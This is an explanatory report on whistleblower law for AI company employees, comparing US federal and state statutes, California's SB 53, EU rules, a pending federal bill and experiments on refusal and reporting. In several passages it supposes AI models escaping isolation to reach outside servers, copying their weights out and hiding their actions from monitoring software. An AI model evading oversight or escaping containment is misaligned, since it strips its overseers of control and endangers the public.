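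In 2011, the Labor Department's review board held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can protect employees who report mail or wire fraud, even if the fraud doesn't harm investors. The board allowed a claim by two employees of Parexel, a company that ran drug trials, who said their colleagues had falsified clinical data. Under this reading, a researcher at a listed company who reports that it is sending customers fabricated safety results might also be protected, though some courts read the act more narrowly.

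Even a successful securities report might not reduce the danger. The SEC can punish a company for misleading investors, but it does not supervise training runs. The company could correct its disclosures by deleting the sentence about isolation tests and start the run anyway.

### Dangers at government contractors

Two federal statutes protect federal contractors' employees who report dangers, including some that involve no legal violation. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code covers contractors for civilian agencies, and section 4701 of title 10 covers those for the Defense Department and NASA. Employees of subcontractors and grant recipients also qualify. Both laws protect reports of mismanagement, waste and legal violations connected with government contracts or grants, as well as reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

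Section 4701 lists danger as a separate item that does not mention contracts. Read literally, it protects an employee of a defense contractor who reports any sufficiently serious danger, even one from a product the government is not buying. Section 4712 lists everything in one long sentence, so it is less clear whether it covers dangers unrelated to government contracts. A court might require some connection with government work under either statute, because that work is the reason Congress regulates these employers.

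The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law protecting federal employees. In a case brought by Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen, and how serious it would be. Lena could argue that her run might kill people within days. She would have more trouble showing that the harm is likely, because a 1% chance may seem small and her evidence is one earlier failure involving a different model.

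It is also uncertain whether Lena works for a contractor. In June 2025, the Defense Department made an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and it made similar awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI the next month. OpenAI's agreement was an "other transaction", a flexible arrangement outside most procurement law. Section 4701 refers to contracts and grants, so the company could argue that this agreement is neither. If Lena worked for a different company in the same group, she would also have to show that her own employer was a contractor or subcontractor.

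Sales to civilian agencies might also give employees whistleblower protection. In August 2025, the General Services Administration announced deals that let federal agencies use OpenAI's and Anthropic's products for $1. If a developer sells directly to an agency, section 4712 protects "an employee of a contractor" even if she does not work on the government's project. If a reseller holds the contract, she must argue that her employer is a subcontractor. These relationships also change. Anthropic and the Defense Department, for example, fell out in early 2026 over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. An employee therefore needs to know which agreements are in force when she reports, and a researcher may have no easy way to find out.

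The recipients include inspectors general (agencies' internal watchdogs), members of Congress, the officials who manage the contract, and law enforcement. Inside the company, the report must go to someone responsible for investigating or addressing misconduct. Lena's research manager might not have that responsibility, so she would be safer also writing to the legal or compliance department.

She has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general about retaliation. The agency can order the contractor to reinstate her and pay her damages and legal costs. If the agency refuses or does not act within 210 days, she can sue. She again has to show only that her report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. Neither statute applies when the work is for an intelligence agency, so they don't cover some of the most sensitive uses of AI.

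### Illinois's danger standard

Illinois applies a similar danger standard to ordinary private employers. To be protected under *Public Act 103-0867*, in force since January 2025, an employee needs a "good faith belief" that her employer's activity breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". She can report it to a government agency, a supervisor, a senior officer or a board member. Threatening to report it is also protected.

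If Lena worked in Chicago, she could report her run without identifying a law it breaks. The act sets no minimum number of deaths and does not specify how the harm must happen. A good-faith test also looks easier to meet than a reasonable-belief test, because it depends more on her honesty than on the quality of her evidence. But the danger must be substantial and specific, so a general fear that AI will end badly would probably not qualify.

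The Illinois act also gives more protection to an employee whom the company had several reasons to dismiss. The employer has a defense if it acted "solely" on grounds other than her protected conduct. Read literally, this defense fails if her report was one of the reasons, even if the company would have fired her anyway. In California, the employer can win on those facts, as Lampkin's did. An Illinois employee can recover her job, back pay with 9% interest, her legal costs, a $10,000 penalty and up to $10,000 in further damages. The state's attorney general can sue on her behalf.

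Illinois protects refusing to take part more narrowly than reporting. It protects an employee who refuses because she believes in good faith that taking part would break the law. She keeps her claim even if she is wrong about the law, whereas in California she would lose it. A belief that the work is dangerous is not enough. Lena would be protected if she told an Illinois official that the run might kill people, but the company could still dismiss her for declining to start it.

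Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, urged California to copy the danger standard. They were responding to a draft state report that seemed to protect employees who reported a lawful danger only if the company had also broken its own policies. They argued that this rule would discourage companies from adopting strict policies, because each promise would give employees another protected ground for complaint. A danger standard avoids that problem, but neither Lena nor her employer can know in advance whether a court would consider a 1% risk substantial.

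Few researchers at the leading AI developers work in Illinois, so the state's statute protects few of them. It is more useful as evidence that a state can protect reports of danger in every industry without first defining what counts as a catastrophe.

### What she can reveal

A retaliation law protects Lena's job, but the company could still sue her over the information in her report. A federal law, section 1833(b) of title 18, gives her immunity from trade-secret claims for confidential reports of suspected violations and lets her include a trade secret in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from the employee under the federal trade-secret act.

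The immunity may not end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity, but the judge refused to dismiss the case because it was not yet clear what he had taken or how he intended to use it. The immunity also does not cover breaking into files. An employee who reports from memory, or from documents her job allows her to read, is much safer than one who copies a whole project folder.

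Section 1102.5 also does not apply to employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, under its subsection (g). If Lena gave the Attorney General a detailed design of the model, the company might argue that it could fire her for revealing it, even though federal law prevented it from suing her for doing so. She can reduce this risk by describing the violation in general terms and offering technical details if an official asks for them.

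Reports to the SEC have stronger protection from confidentiality agreements. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that threatened witnesses in internal investigations with discipline if they discussed the matter without permission, although it had no evidence that KBR had ever used the threat. In 2023, it fined a private energy company, Monolith Resources, over agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. So the rule also covers private AI companies, and whistleblowers relied on it in their 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements. The rule does not cover messages to journalists or to an agency with no role in securities law.

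Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. LawAI argues that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a developer could obtain a competitor's model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) by hiring one employee who had access to them. Companies would then have less reason to pay for research. Publishing a method for getting dangerous help from a model, such as help building biological weapons, could also assist criminals or foreign governments, even if the employee meant it as a warning.

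These arguments are strong against protecting every public post but much weaker against protecting confidential reports to the government. Bullock and Arnold propose a secure government hotline or office for AI reports, with set procedures for handling and acting on them. Companies would face less risk of a leak to competitors, and employees would have more reason to expect a response. The office would need secure computers and staff who understand the reports, and hackers could target a state agency. The agency could lower that risk by collecting less information. To judge Lena's warning, an official needs to know how the isolation failed and when the run begins, but doesn't need the model's weights or training code.

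The trade-secret immunity does not cover confidential reports of dangers that break no law. Even in Illinois, which forbids an employer to punish Lena for reporting such a danger to an official, the company could still sue her over the secrets in her report. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger.

### Coverage compared

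The last column assumes that Lena believes the run is lawful but dangerous.

| Law | Who is covered | What she may report, and with what belief | To whom | Procedure and remedy | Lena's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California § 1102.5(b) | Employees in California | A violation of law, with reasonable cause | Government, a superior, or a colleague able to investigate or correct it | Lawsuit or Labor Commissioner complaint; damages, up to $10,000 penalty, legal fees | Not covered |
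| Sarbanes-Oxley § 806 | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and some contractors | Listed frauds or a breach of SEC rules, with reasonable belief | Federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague able to investigate | Labor Department within 180 days, then federal court; reinstatement, back pay, other losses | Only if it makes a statement to investors or customers fraudulent |
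| Dodd-Frank | Employees of listed or private companies | A possible securities violation, with reasonable belief | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation | Federal court, usually within six years; reinstatement, double back pay; possible award | Only if it makes a statement to investors misleading |
| Federal contractor laws (41 U.S.C. § 4712; 10 U.S.C. § 4701) | Employees of contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients, except on intelligence work | Contract abuses or a substantial and specific danger, with reasonable belief | Inspector general, Congress, contract officials, law enforcement, or a colleague responsible for misconduct | Inspector general within three years, then federal court; reinstatement, damages | Possible if her employer counts as a contractor |
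| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees in Illinois | A violation of law or a substantial and specific danger, in good faith | Government, a supervisor, a senior officer or a board member | Lawsuit; reinstatement, back pay with 9% interest, up to $20,000 in penalty and extra damages | Covered if the danger is substantial and specific, but only if she works there |

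## Whistleblower laws written for AI companies

California's general whistleblower law does not help employees like Lena, who think a run is dangerous but lawful. SB 53 partly fills this gap for staff at AI developers who report such a danger, and a bill in Congress would fill more of it.

### Who counts as a covered employee in California

California's SB 53 gives its fullest protection to a "covered employee", which the enacted text defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, a harmful theft of a model's weights, and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

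The number of people this covers depends on the meaning of "responsible". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because they protect the model weights from theft. A narrow reading might include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. Lena has a good argument that she is covered if choosing the isolation setup is part of her job. If she only trains models and another team handles isolation, the company can argue that someone else was responsible for the risk she noticed.

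Companies write the job descriptions, so they can influence who qualifies for this protection. A company that gives one small team all formal responsibility for safety may leave the rest of its staff without it, including the engineers most likely to see a problem first. An employee could try to qualify by asking her manager to confirm in writing that she is responsible for the safety of a run.

The employer must also be a "frontier developer", meaning it has trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. The number has probably grown since. Companies do not always publish how much computing power they use, so a job applicant may not know whether the law would cover her.

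### The danger she must have in mind

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". As well as causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, the incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
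- committing a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The act excludes dangers from lawful federal government activity and from information available elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion.

In the earlier example, Lena's run had a 1% chance of causing serious harm. If one serious accident in twenty would meet the threshold, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 2,000. The act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but does not define what probability is material. The company would argue that 1 in 2,000 is too small to count, and Lena would argue that it is far too large to dismiss when the event could kill dozens of people.

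An employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy overstated the problem when she told San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. But the employee's belief must be about harm on the scale set by the law's definition. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and neither would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a human directs a model to carry out, whatever its size.

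A covered employee can report a future catastrophe or any violation of SB 53, whether or not anyone has been hurt. San Francisco Public Press also reported that, apart from predicted catastrophes, the law protects employees only after a safety problem has caused death or injury, but that seems to confuse two definitions. Most types of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, but the list of those incidents determines which employees are covered and which events companies must report, not what covered employees can report.

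Employees who are not covered can still report violations of SB 53 under section 1102.5. If the run goes ahead and the agent hides its actions from the monitoring software in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, the developer must report this to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it does not, any employee who reasonably believes it has broken this rule can report the violation.

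### Where the report goes

The act protects reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the act leaves unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The Attorney General is a safer choice, since the act lets covered employees use that office's whistleblower hotline.

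A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It must give an employee who uses the channel monthly updates on its investigation, and share each quarter's reports with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. If Lena used the channel on Friday, her first update might come weeks after Monday's launch, and the directors might not see her report for three months.

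An employee may use the internal channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, but the act bans retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that an employee who meets only the good-faith standard has no claim under the act if the company identifies and punishes her. The act does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her.

A report to the Attorney General may not stop the run either. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for violating SB 53, but LawAI finds no clear mandate for the office to intervene when a danger involves no legal violation.

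### Proof and remedies in California

If the company retaliates, SB 53 applies the same contributing-factor test as section 1102.5. A covered employee can also ask for a court order before the case ends. The judge must grant appropriate temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must also consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal.

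SB 53 mentions legal fees but does not list back pay or other damages. Luskin considers this a serious omission, while LawAI assumes that the usual Labor Code remedies apply. An employee could reduce the uncertainty by adding a public-policy claim based on SB 53. Luskin also notes that SB 53, unlike the federal bill, does not void arbitration agreements. California had little choice, since the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state bans on them.

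### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected many more people. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version describes protections for employees and contractors of large developers. San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts also covered board members and officers, and that legislators replaced the broad definition between 2 and 5 September 2025, weeks before the governor signed the bill. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft and called the narrowing "concerning".

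Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the outlet he could not recall the details of the amendments. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance". The available legislative records do not show who asked for the new definition.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, has defended the compromise. He said that if the protections covered too many people, more of them might use them unfairly, and that his group took the companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously. Another advantage of covering a narrow group, according to LawAI, is that people responsible for these risks can usually judge them best.

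The trade-secret argument justifies little of the narrowing. Any employee can already report a violation of SB 53 to the Attorney General, and that report may contain the same secrets as a report about a danger that breaks no law. The act also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. Expertise is a better argument, but Lena knows more about this run than a safety analyst who has never seen its code.

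### Whether anyone has used the law

The best-known recent lawsuit by an AI safety whistleblower in California probably does not rely on SB 53, because the alleged firing took place more than three months before the law took effect. Devin Kim, a former engineering leader at xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim says xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba rejected his safety proposals and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. The companies did not immediately comment.

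Under the older law, an employee who reports a danger has to connect it to unlawful conduct, as Kim's complaint does. It alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts, from fomenting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. Under SB 53, a covered employee could report the weapons risk without identifying a law that the company was about to break, but would still need to identify one to report the discrimination risk.

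Other employees may have used SB 53 without attracting attention. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymized information each year about the reports the office has reviewed. This should give the first official indication of how often employees use the law.

### New York and Illinois

New York passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, but San Francisco Public Press reports that the state will rely on its existing whistleblower statute to protect AI employees. That statute, section 740 of the New York Labor Law, is broader than SB 53. It protects current and former employees and individual contractors who report an activity they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can qualify as such a danger.

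Section 740 also protects someone who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" such an activity. If Lena worked in her company's New York office, she could argue that the law protects her refusal to start the run, even though the run is lawful. Unlike in New Jersey, she would not have to find a professional code or public policy that forbids it. She would still need reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is substantial and specific, and a court might decide that a 1% risk is neither. If she won, she could recover her job, lost pay and legal costs, and punitive damages if the retaliation was willful or malicious.

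Lena would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the company before going to a public body. She has already told her manager, and New York waives the requirement when the employee reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to the public.

The Illinois act described earlier applies a similar danger standard to reports but not to refusals. When the new AI laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027, employees will also be able to report a breach of either as a violation of law.

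### Rules in the European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants. It can also protect a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives if the company retaliates against them. SB 53 lacks this protection, which LawAI considers a real weakness because both partners in San Francisco area couples often work in AI.

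A whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach of EU law. A "breach" can include conduct that technically complies with a rule but defeats its purpose. Once she shows that she made a report and suffered harm at work, the law presumes that the harm was retaliation, and her employer has to justify its decision. She therefore does not have to prove that her report was a contributing factor. Companies cannot remove these rights by contract.

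The directive protects an employee who goes public, such as by contacting a journalist, if the authorities have failed to act in time or if she reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The California and New York statutes offer private-sector employees no comparable protection.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a secure reporting channel in November 2025. Employees can submit reports in any official EU language and remain anonymous even while answering follow-up questions. Reports of breaches go directly to an agency that can investigate and fine the provider.

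Even so, a colleague of Lena's in Dublin might struggle to report this run. She needs a breach to report, and the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. She could argue that the act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from their development. The directive also doesn't give her a general right to refuse the work. Lena could send a report to the AI Office from California, but EU law would probably not protect her job there.

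### The federal bill, clause by clause

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. It has no computing threshold, so it would cover a hospital's AI developer as well as a frontier laboratory.

The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let a person acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means". This definition might help Lena, because her isolation setup has already let a model reach an outside server. If the new agent could copy its weights to a server where an outsider could take them, she could report a security lapse without having to show any danger to the public.

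An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The definition does not require a minimum number of deaths or a particular cause. Lena could report that her manager had decided to go ahead despite her warning about a danger. She would need a reasonable belief, not proof, that his response was inadequate.

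She could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who she reasonably believes can address the problem. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, so a company could still object if she broke into files to get her evidence.

The bill takes its procedure from the law for airline whistleblowers. An employee complains to the Labor Department and needs to show only that her report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. If the department takes longer than 180 days to reach a final decision, she can sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The bill allows up to six years for the lawsuit, but it also appears to adopt the airline law's 90-day deadline for the initial complaint. An employee who missed this deadline could lose her claim.

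If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. No employment contract can waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate skip a debate and vote unless a member objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. There is no public sign that either chamber has passed it since. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but the bill already has supporters in both parties.

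### Changes the AI Whistleblower Initiative wants

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps insiders raise concerns, supports the bill but published proposed amendments in July 2026, set out in Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues' *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026).

**Refusing unlawful orders.** The amendment would protect someone who refuses an order that she reasonably believes would violate federal law or a state law on AI. The group cites the statute for federal employees as precedent, but that statute protects refusal only when the order "would require" a violation. The proposed wording is more generous than both that statute and California's refusal clause. If Lena reasonably concluded that the run breached her company's published framework, and so SB 53, she could refuse to start it. But she would have no protection if she only thought the run was dangerous, and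 New York's clause would help her more.

**Deleting "failure to appropriately respond".** Gitau and colleagues argue that the phrase has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and that a company could cite any response, however superficial, as a defense. The phrase may also leave the earliest warning unprotected. Suppose an employee discovers a previously unknown danger, tells her manager, and is immediately fired. When she gave the warning, the company had not yet failed to respond, because it had only just learned of the danger.

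Employers have a reasonable case for keeping some version of the phrase. AI developers deliberately study dangerous capabilities, and without it an employee could report to the government a risk that her company was already handling well. Congress could keep the requirement for reports to outsiders and drop it for internal ones. That would protect employees who first raise a concern inside the company and give the company time to deal with it.

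**Outside evaluators.** Some companies let independent organizations test unreleased models, often without pay. These evaluators may be the first to notice that a company has misreported a test result, but the bill protects only people who receive compensation from the employer. Gitau and colleagues would also protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

This is a sensible aim, but the wording could also cover thousands of customers who accept written terms to try an early version of a product. The bill's remedies would also fit evaluators poorly. A company could retaliate by ending an organization's access, and double back pay would not help an evaluator who still had her job and salary. A narrower amendment could cover people who test a model's safety and let a court restore their access.

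The bill doubles "back pay" without saying whether that includes equity. In self-reported data from Gitau and colleagues, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If half of that engineer's pay is equity and she is out of work for a year, double back pay based on salary alone comes to $557,000, which only replaces what she would have earned. If a court counts the equity too, she receives about $1.1 million. She could also claim the lost stock as compensatory damages, but courts often treat such losses as speculative. Naming equity in the bill would reduce that uncertainty for employees deciding whether to report.

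**Visa status.** Withdrawing a worker's visa petition in response to a report would count as retaliation. An employee who credibly showed that her status was at risk could receive work authorization and protection from deportation for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. This addresses the 60-day limit on finding a new sponsor better than any damages award could, because she would not have to win her case first. It could also encourage weak complaints from employees who expect to lose their jobs for other reasons, though the evidence requirement would discourage some of these. Immigration provisions might also make the bill harder to pass.

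The group also wants judges to be able to restore an employee's job while her case continues. The bill may already offer something similar, since the airline law lets the Labor Department order preliminary reinstatement after an initial investigation. The proposed civil penalty of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue would be a larger change. A company with $20 billion in revenue could owe up to $200 million, compared with $10,000 under California's Labor Code. Managers who knowingly retaliated could face up to a year in prison, or five if the employee had reported a danger to the public. The prison terms would make Lena's manager personally responsible for how he treats her, though not for the run itself.

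### Employers' objections

Gandhi said that AI companies feared losing their trade secrets and being "dragged in public or in private" by whistleblowers. The federal bill gives them more reason to worry than SB 53 does. Under the bill, an employee could send technical details to any member of Congress, and the Constitution protects a member who reveals them in a floor speech. The bill's ban on forced arbitration would also move disputes from private hearings to open court.

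A company could add that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague to guide its managers. Gitau and colleagues reply that courts have interpreted the phrase for three decades in cases about federal employees. Those cases help, but they do not settle how likely an AI accident must be to qualify. Employers can also object that poor performers might file safety reports to protect their jobs, and that a company has to pay lawyers even if it defeats such a claim.

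The concern about secrets depends on where reports go. Sending them to a secure government office like the one Bullock and Arnold propose would reduce it without limiting who can make them, so the law could still protect every employee.

The table compares these rules for a run that is dangerous but that Lena believes is lawful.

| Law | People it protects | Reporting the danger | Refusing to start the run |
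|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Protected only if the danger is catastrophic | Not protected |
| New York section 740 (in force) | Employees and individual contractors | Protected if substantial and specific | Protected on the same terms |
| EU directive (in force for AI Act breaches) | Nearly anyone who learns of a breach through work | Protected only if it involves a breach | No general right |
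| Federal bill as introduced | Employees and contractors | Protected if the company has not responded appropriately | Not protected |
| Federal bill with the proposed amendments | Also anyone with access under a written agreement | Protected if substantial and specific | Protected only if she believes the order is illegal |

### What federal pre-emption would do

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. In their place, the draft would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

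The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, which covers catastrophic risk, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. According to Trahan's office, the plan would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

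SB 53's safety rules are clearly laws about model development, so pre-emption would suspend them. Its employee provisions are harder to classify. They might survive because they are in the Labor Code and regulate how employers treat staff. But they apply only to frontier developers, so a company could argue they also regulate model development. SB 53 does not apply, by its own terms, where federal law pre-empts it.

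If the safety rules alone were suspended, a covered employee could still report a catastrophic danger, but not a breach of SB 53's framework requirement, which would no longer be in force. Section 1102.5 would partly make up for this because it protects reports of federal violations, which would include breaches of the new federal duties. The federal whistleblower bill would also cover those breaches if Congress passed it.

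If the employee provisions were suspended too, Californians would lose their only AI-specific right to report a danger that isn't illegal. New York's section 740 and the Illinois act would be safer from suspension because they apply to every industry.

President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state laws and consider withholding funds from states that have them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order does not cancel SB 53, so employees can still rely on the law unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

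A federal contract could weaken the law sooner. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defense contract forbade staff from discussing a model with anyone outside the project, the company could argue that the clause overrides an employee's right to report the model's dangers to California's Attorney General.

Obernolte also co-sponsors the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so Congress could combine it with pre-emption in one package. The package would replace a covered California employee's right to report catastrophes with a broader right that also includes smaller dangers. Pre-emption alone could leave that employee with only California's general whistleblower law.

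## What controlled experiments found

These laws can reduce risk only if employees respond to them. Psychologists and economists have tested how people respond to such incentives by giving them a chance to take part in wrongdoing, refuse to take part, or report it. Many of these experiments randomly assign rewards, penalties or protection, so differences in behavior are probably due to the incentives rather than to differences between the people. However, the wrongdoing is usually minor and the sums of money are small.

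### Refusing a request

In 2012, the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange published an experiment with 149 students in Amsterdam. An experimenter told each student about a study of sensory deprivation, in which people spend time cut off from sights and sounds. He said that earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated, and that he wanted to repeat the study with students. He asked the student to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to sign up, without mentioning the bad effects. He then left the student in the room with forms for reporting the study to an ethics committee on the desk.

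"To Defy or Not to Defy" (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) tested whether students would write a message encouraging others to join an unethical sensory deprivation study. About 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported the study. The experimenter had not threatened anyone, so the students who complied had no retaliation to fear, and protection from it would have done little for them. Nine of the 14 students who reported the study also wrote the message. An employee at an AI company could similarly report a risky training run and then start it.

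The researchers described the same situation to another 138 students and asked what they would do. 4% expected to comply, 32% to refuse and 65% to report. An AI employee who says in a survey that she would refuse dangerous work may be just as mistaken about herself. Personality tests did not distinguish the students who complied from the others, although with 21 refusers and 14 reporters, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Some students may have complied because they assumed the committee would stop the study.

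People refused more often in an earlier experiment. In *Defying unjust authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person, actually an actor, whenever he failed a trial. Only 30% followed the orders throughout. One likely reason so many refused is that they were dealing directly with the person they were hurting, whereas the harm in the Amsterdam study lay in the future. Lena's case is more like the Amsterdam study, because she will never meet the hospital patients her run might hurt.

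### Seeing others refuse

In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter ordered participants to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. In the best-known versions, about 65% of participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

In one variation, the participant worked beside two more actors who posed as volunteers. One quit at 150 volts and the other at 210, and only 4 of the 40 participants continued to the maximum voltage. In another variation, an actor pressed the switch while the participant did a supporting task, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. A large training run also divides the work, so most contributors do only supporting tasks.

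The first variation suggests that Lena's colleagues might refuse more readily after watching others refuse, even if the law and their pay stay the same. But Milgram thought one reason for the effect was that the rebels suffered no consequences. OpenAI employees who saw the company fire three outspoken researchers may have concluded that defiance does have consequences.

Historians and psychologists have raised serious doubts about these experiments. Recordings show that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed reluctant participants harder than Milgram's published account implied. Only a little over half of the participants later said they had fully believed the shocks were real, and a 2020 reanalysis by Gina Perry and colleagues found that these participants tended to stop earlier. The 65% figure may therefore overstate how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger.

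The effect of seeing others refuse is also uncertain. In Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication of Milgram's experiment, 70% of participants were willing to go past 150 volts. In a separate group that first saw one other person refuse, 63% were willing. With 30 to 40 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. One refusal may be much less persuasive than two, or Milgram's result may have depended on his setup.

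### Duties, fines and rewards

*The incentives matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) compared several legal rules by asking more than 2,000 employees to imagine discovering fraud by their employer. Depending on the group, the law in the scenario protected people who reported, required them to report, fined them for silence or offered them a small or large reward.

The rules made little difference to employees who already felt strongly that they should report. Employees with weak moral motivation were most willing to report when the law offered a high reward or threatened a fine. This fits the model described earlier, in which penalties can change the behavior of people who feel little reluctance about the work. However, the differences between the rules were fairly small, and these employees were predicting their own behavior, which the Amsterdam students did very badly.

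In *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) used real money in an experiment with 505 people, recruited at a German university and put into groups of five. One member could take an extra 20 points, worth €1. Doing so also gave a second member 20 points, took 40 points from a third and did not affect the other two. One of those two was an "authority" who could punish the wrongdoer but would find out only if somebody reported the act.

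Reporting cost 6 points, or €0.30. Some groups had no added incentive, and others were only told that they were obliged to report. The rest were offered a reward of 10 or 50 points for reporting, or faced a fine of 10 or 50 points for staying silent. The table shows the share willing to report.

| | Gained from the wrong | Unaffected | Lost from the wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 12% | 18% | 71% | 33% |
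| Duty only | 47% | 41% | 76% | 55% |
| Low reward | 44% | 88% | 100% | 77% |
| High reward | 78% | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| Low fine | 87% | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| High fine | 94% | 89% | 100% | 94% |

The first column is the most relevant to an AI company, because employees with stock gain when a risky project succeeds. With no incentive, only 12% of the people who gained were willing to report. Each percentage for a single role comes from 15 to 18 people, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the gap between 12% and 71% is too large to plausibly be chance.

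The low fine and the low reward each left a person who reported 4 points better off than one who stayed silent, yet the fine produced more reporting, perhaps because people dislike losing money more than they like gaining it.

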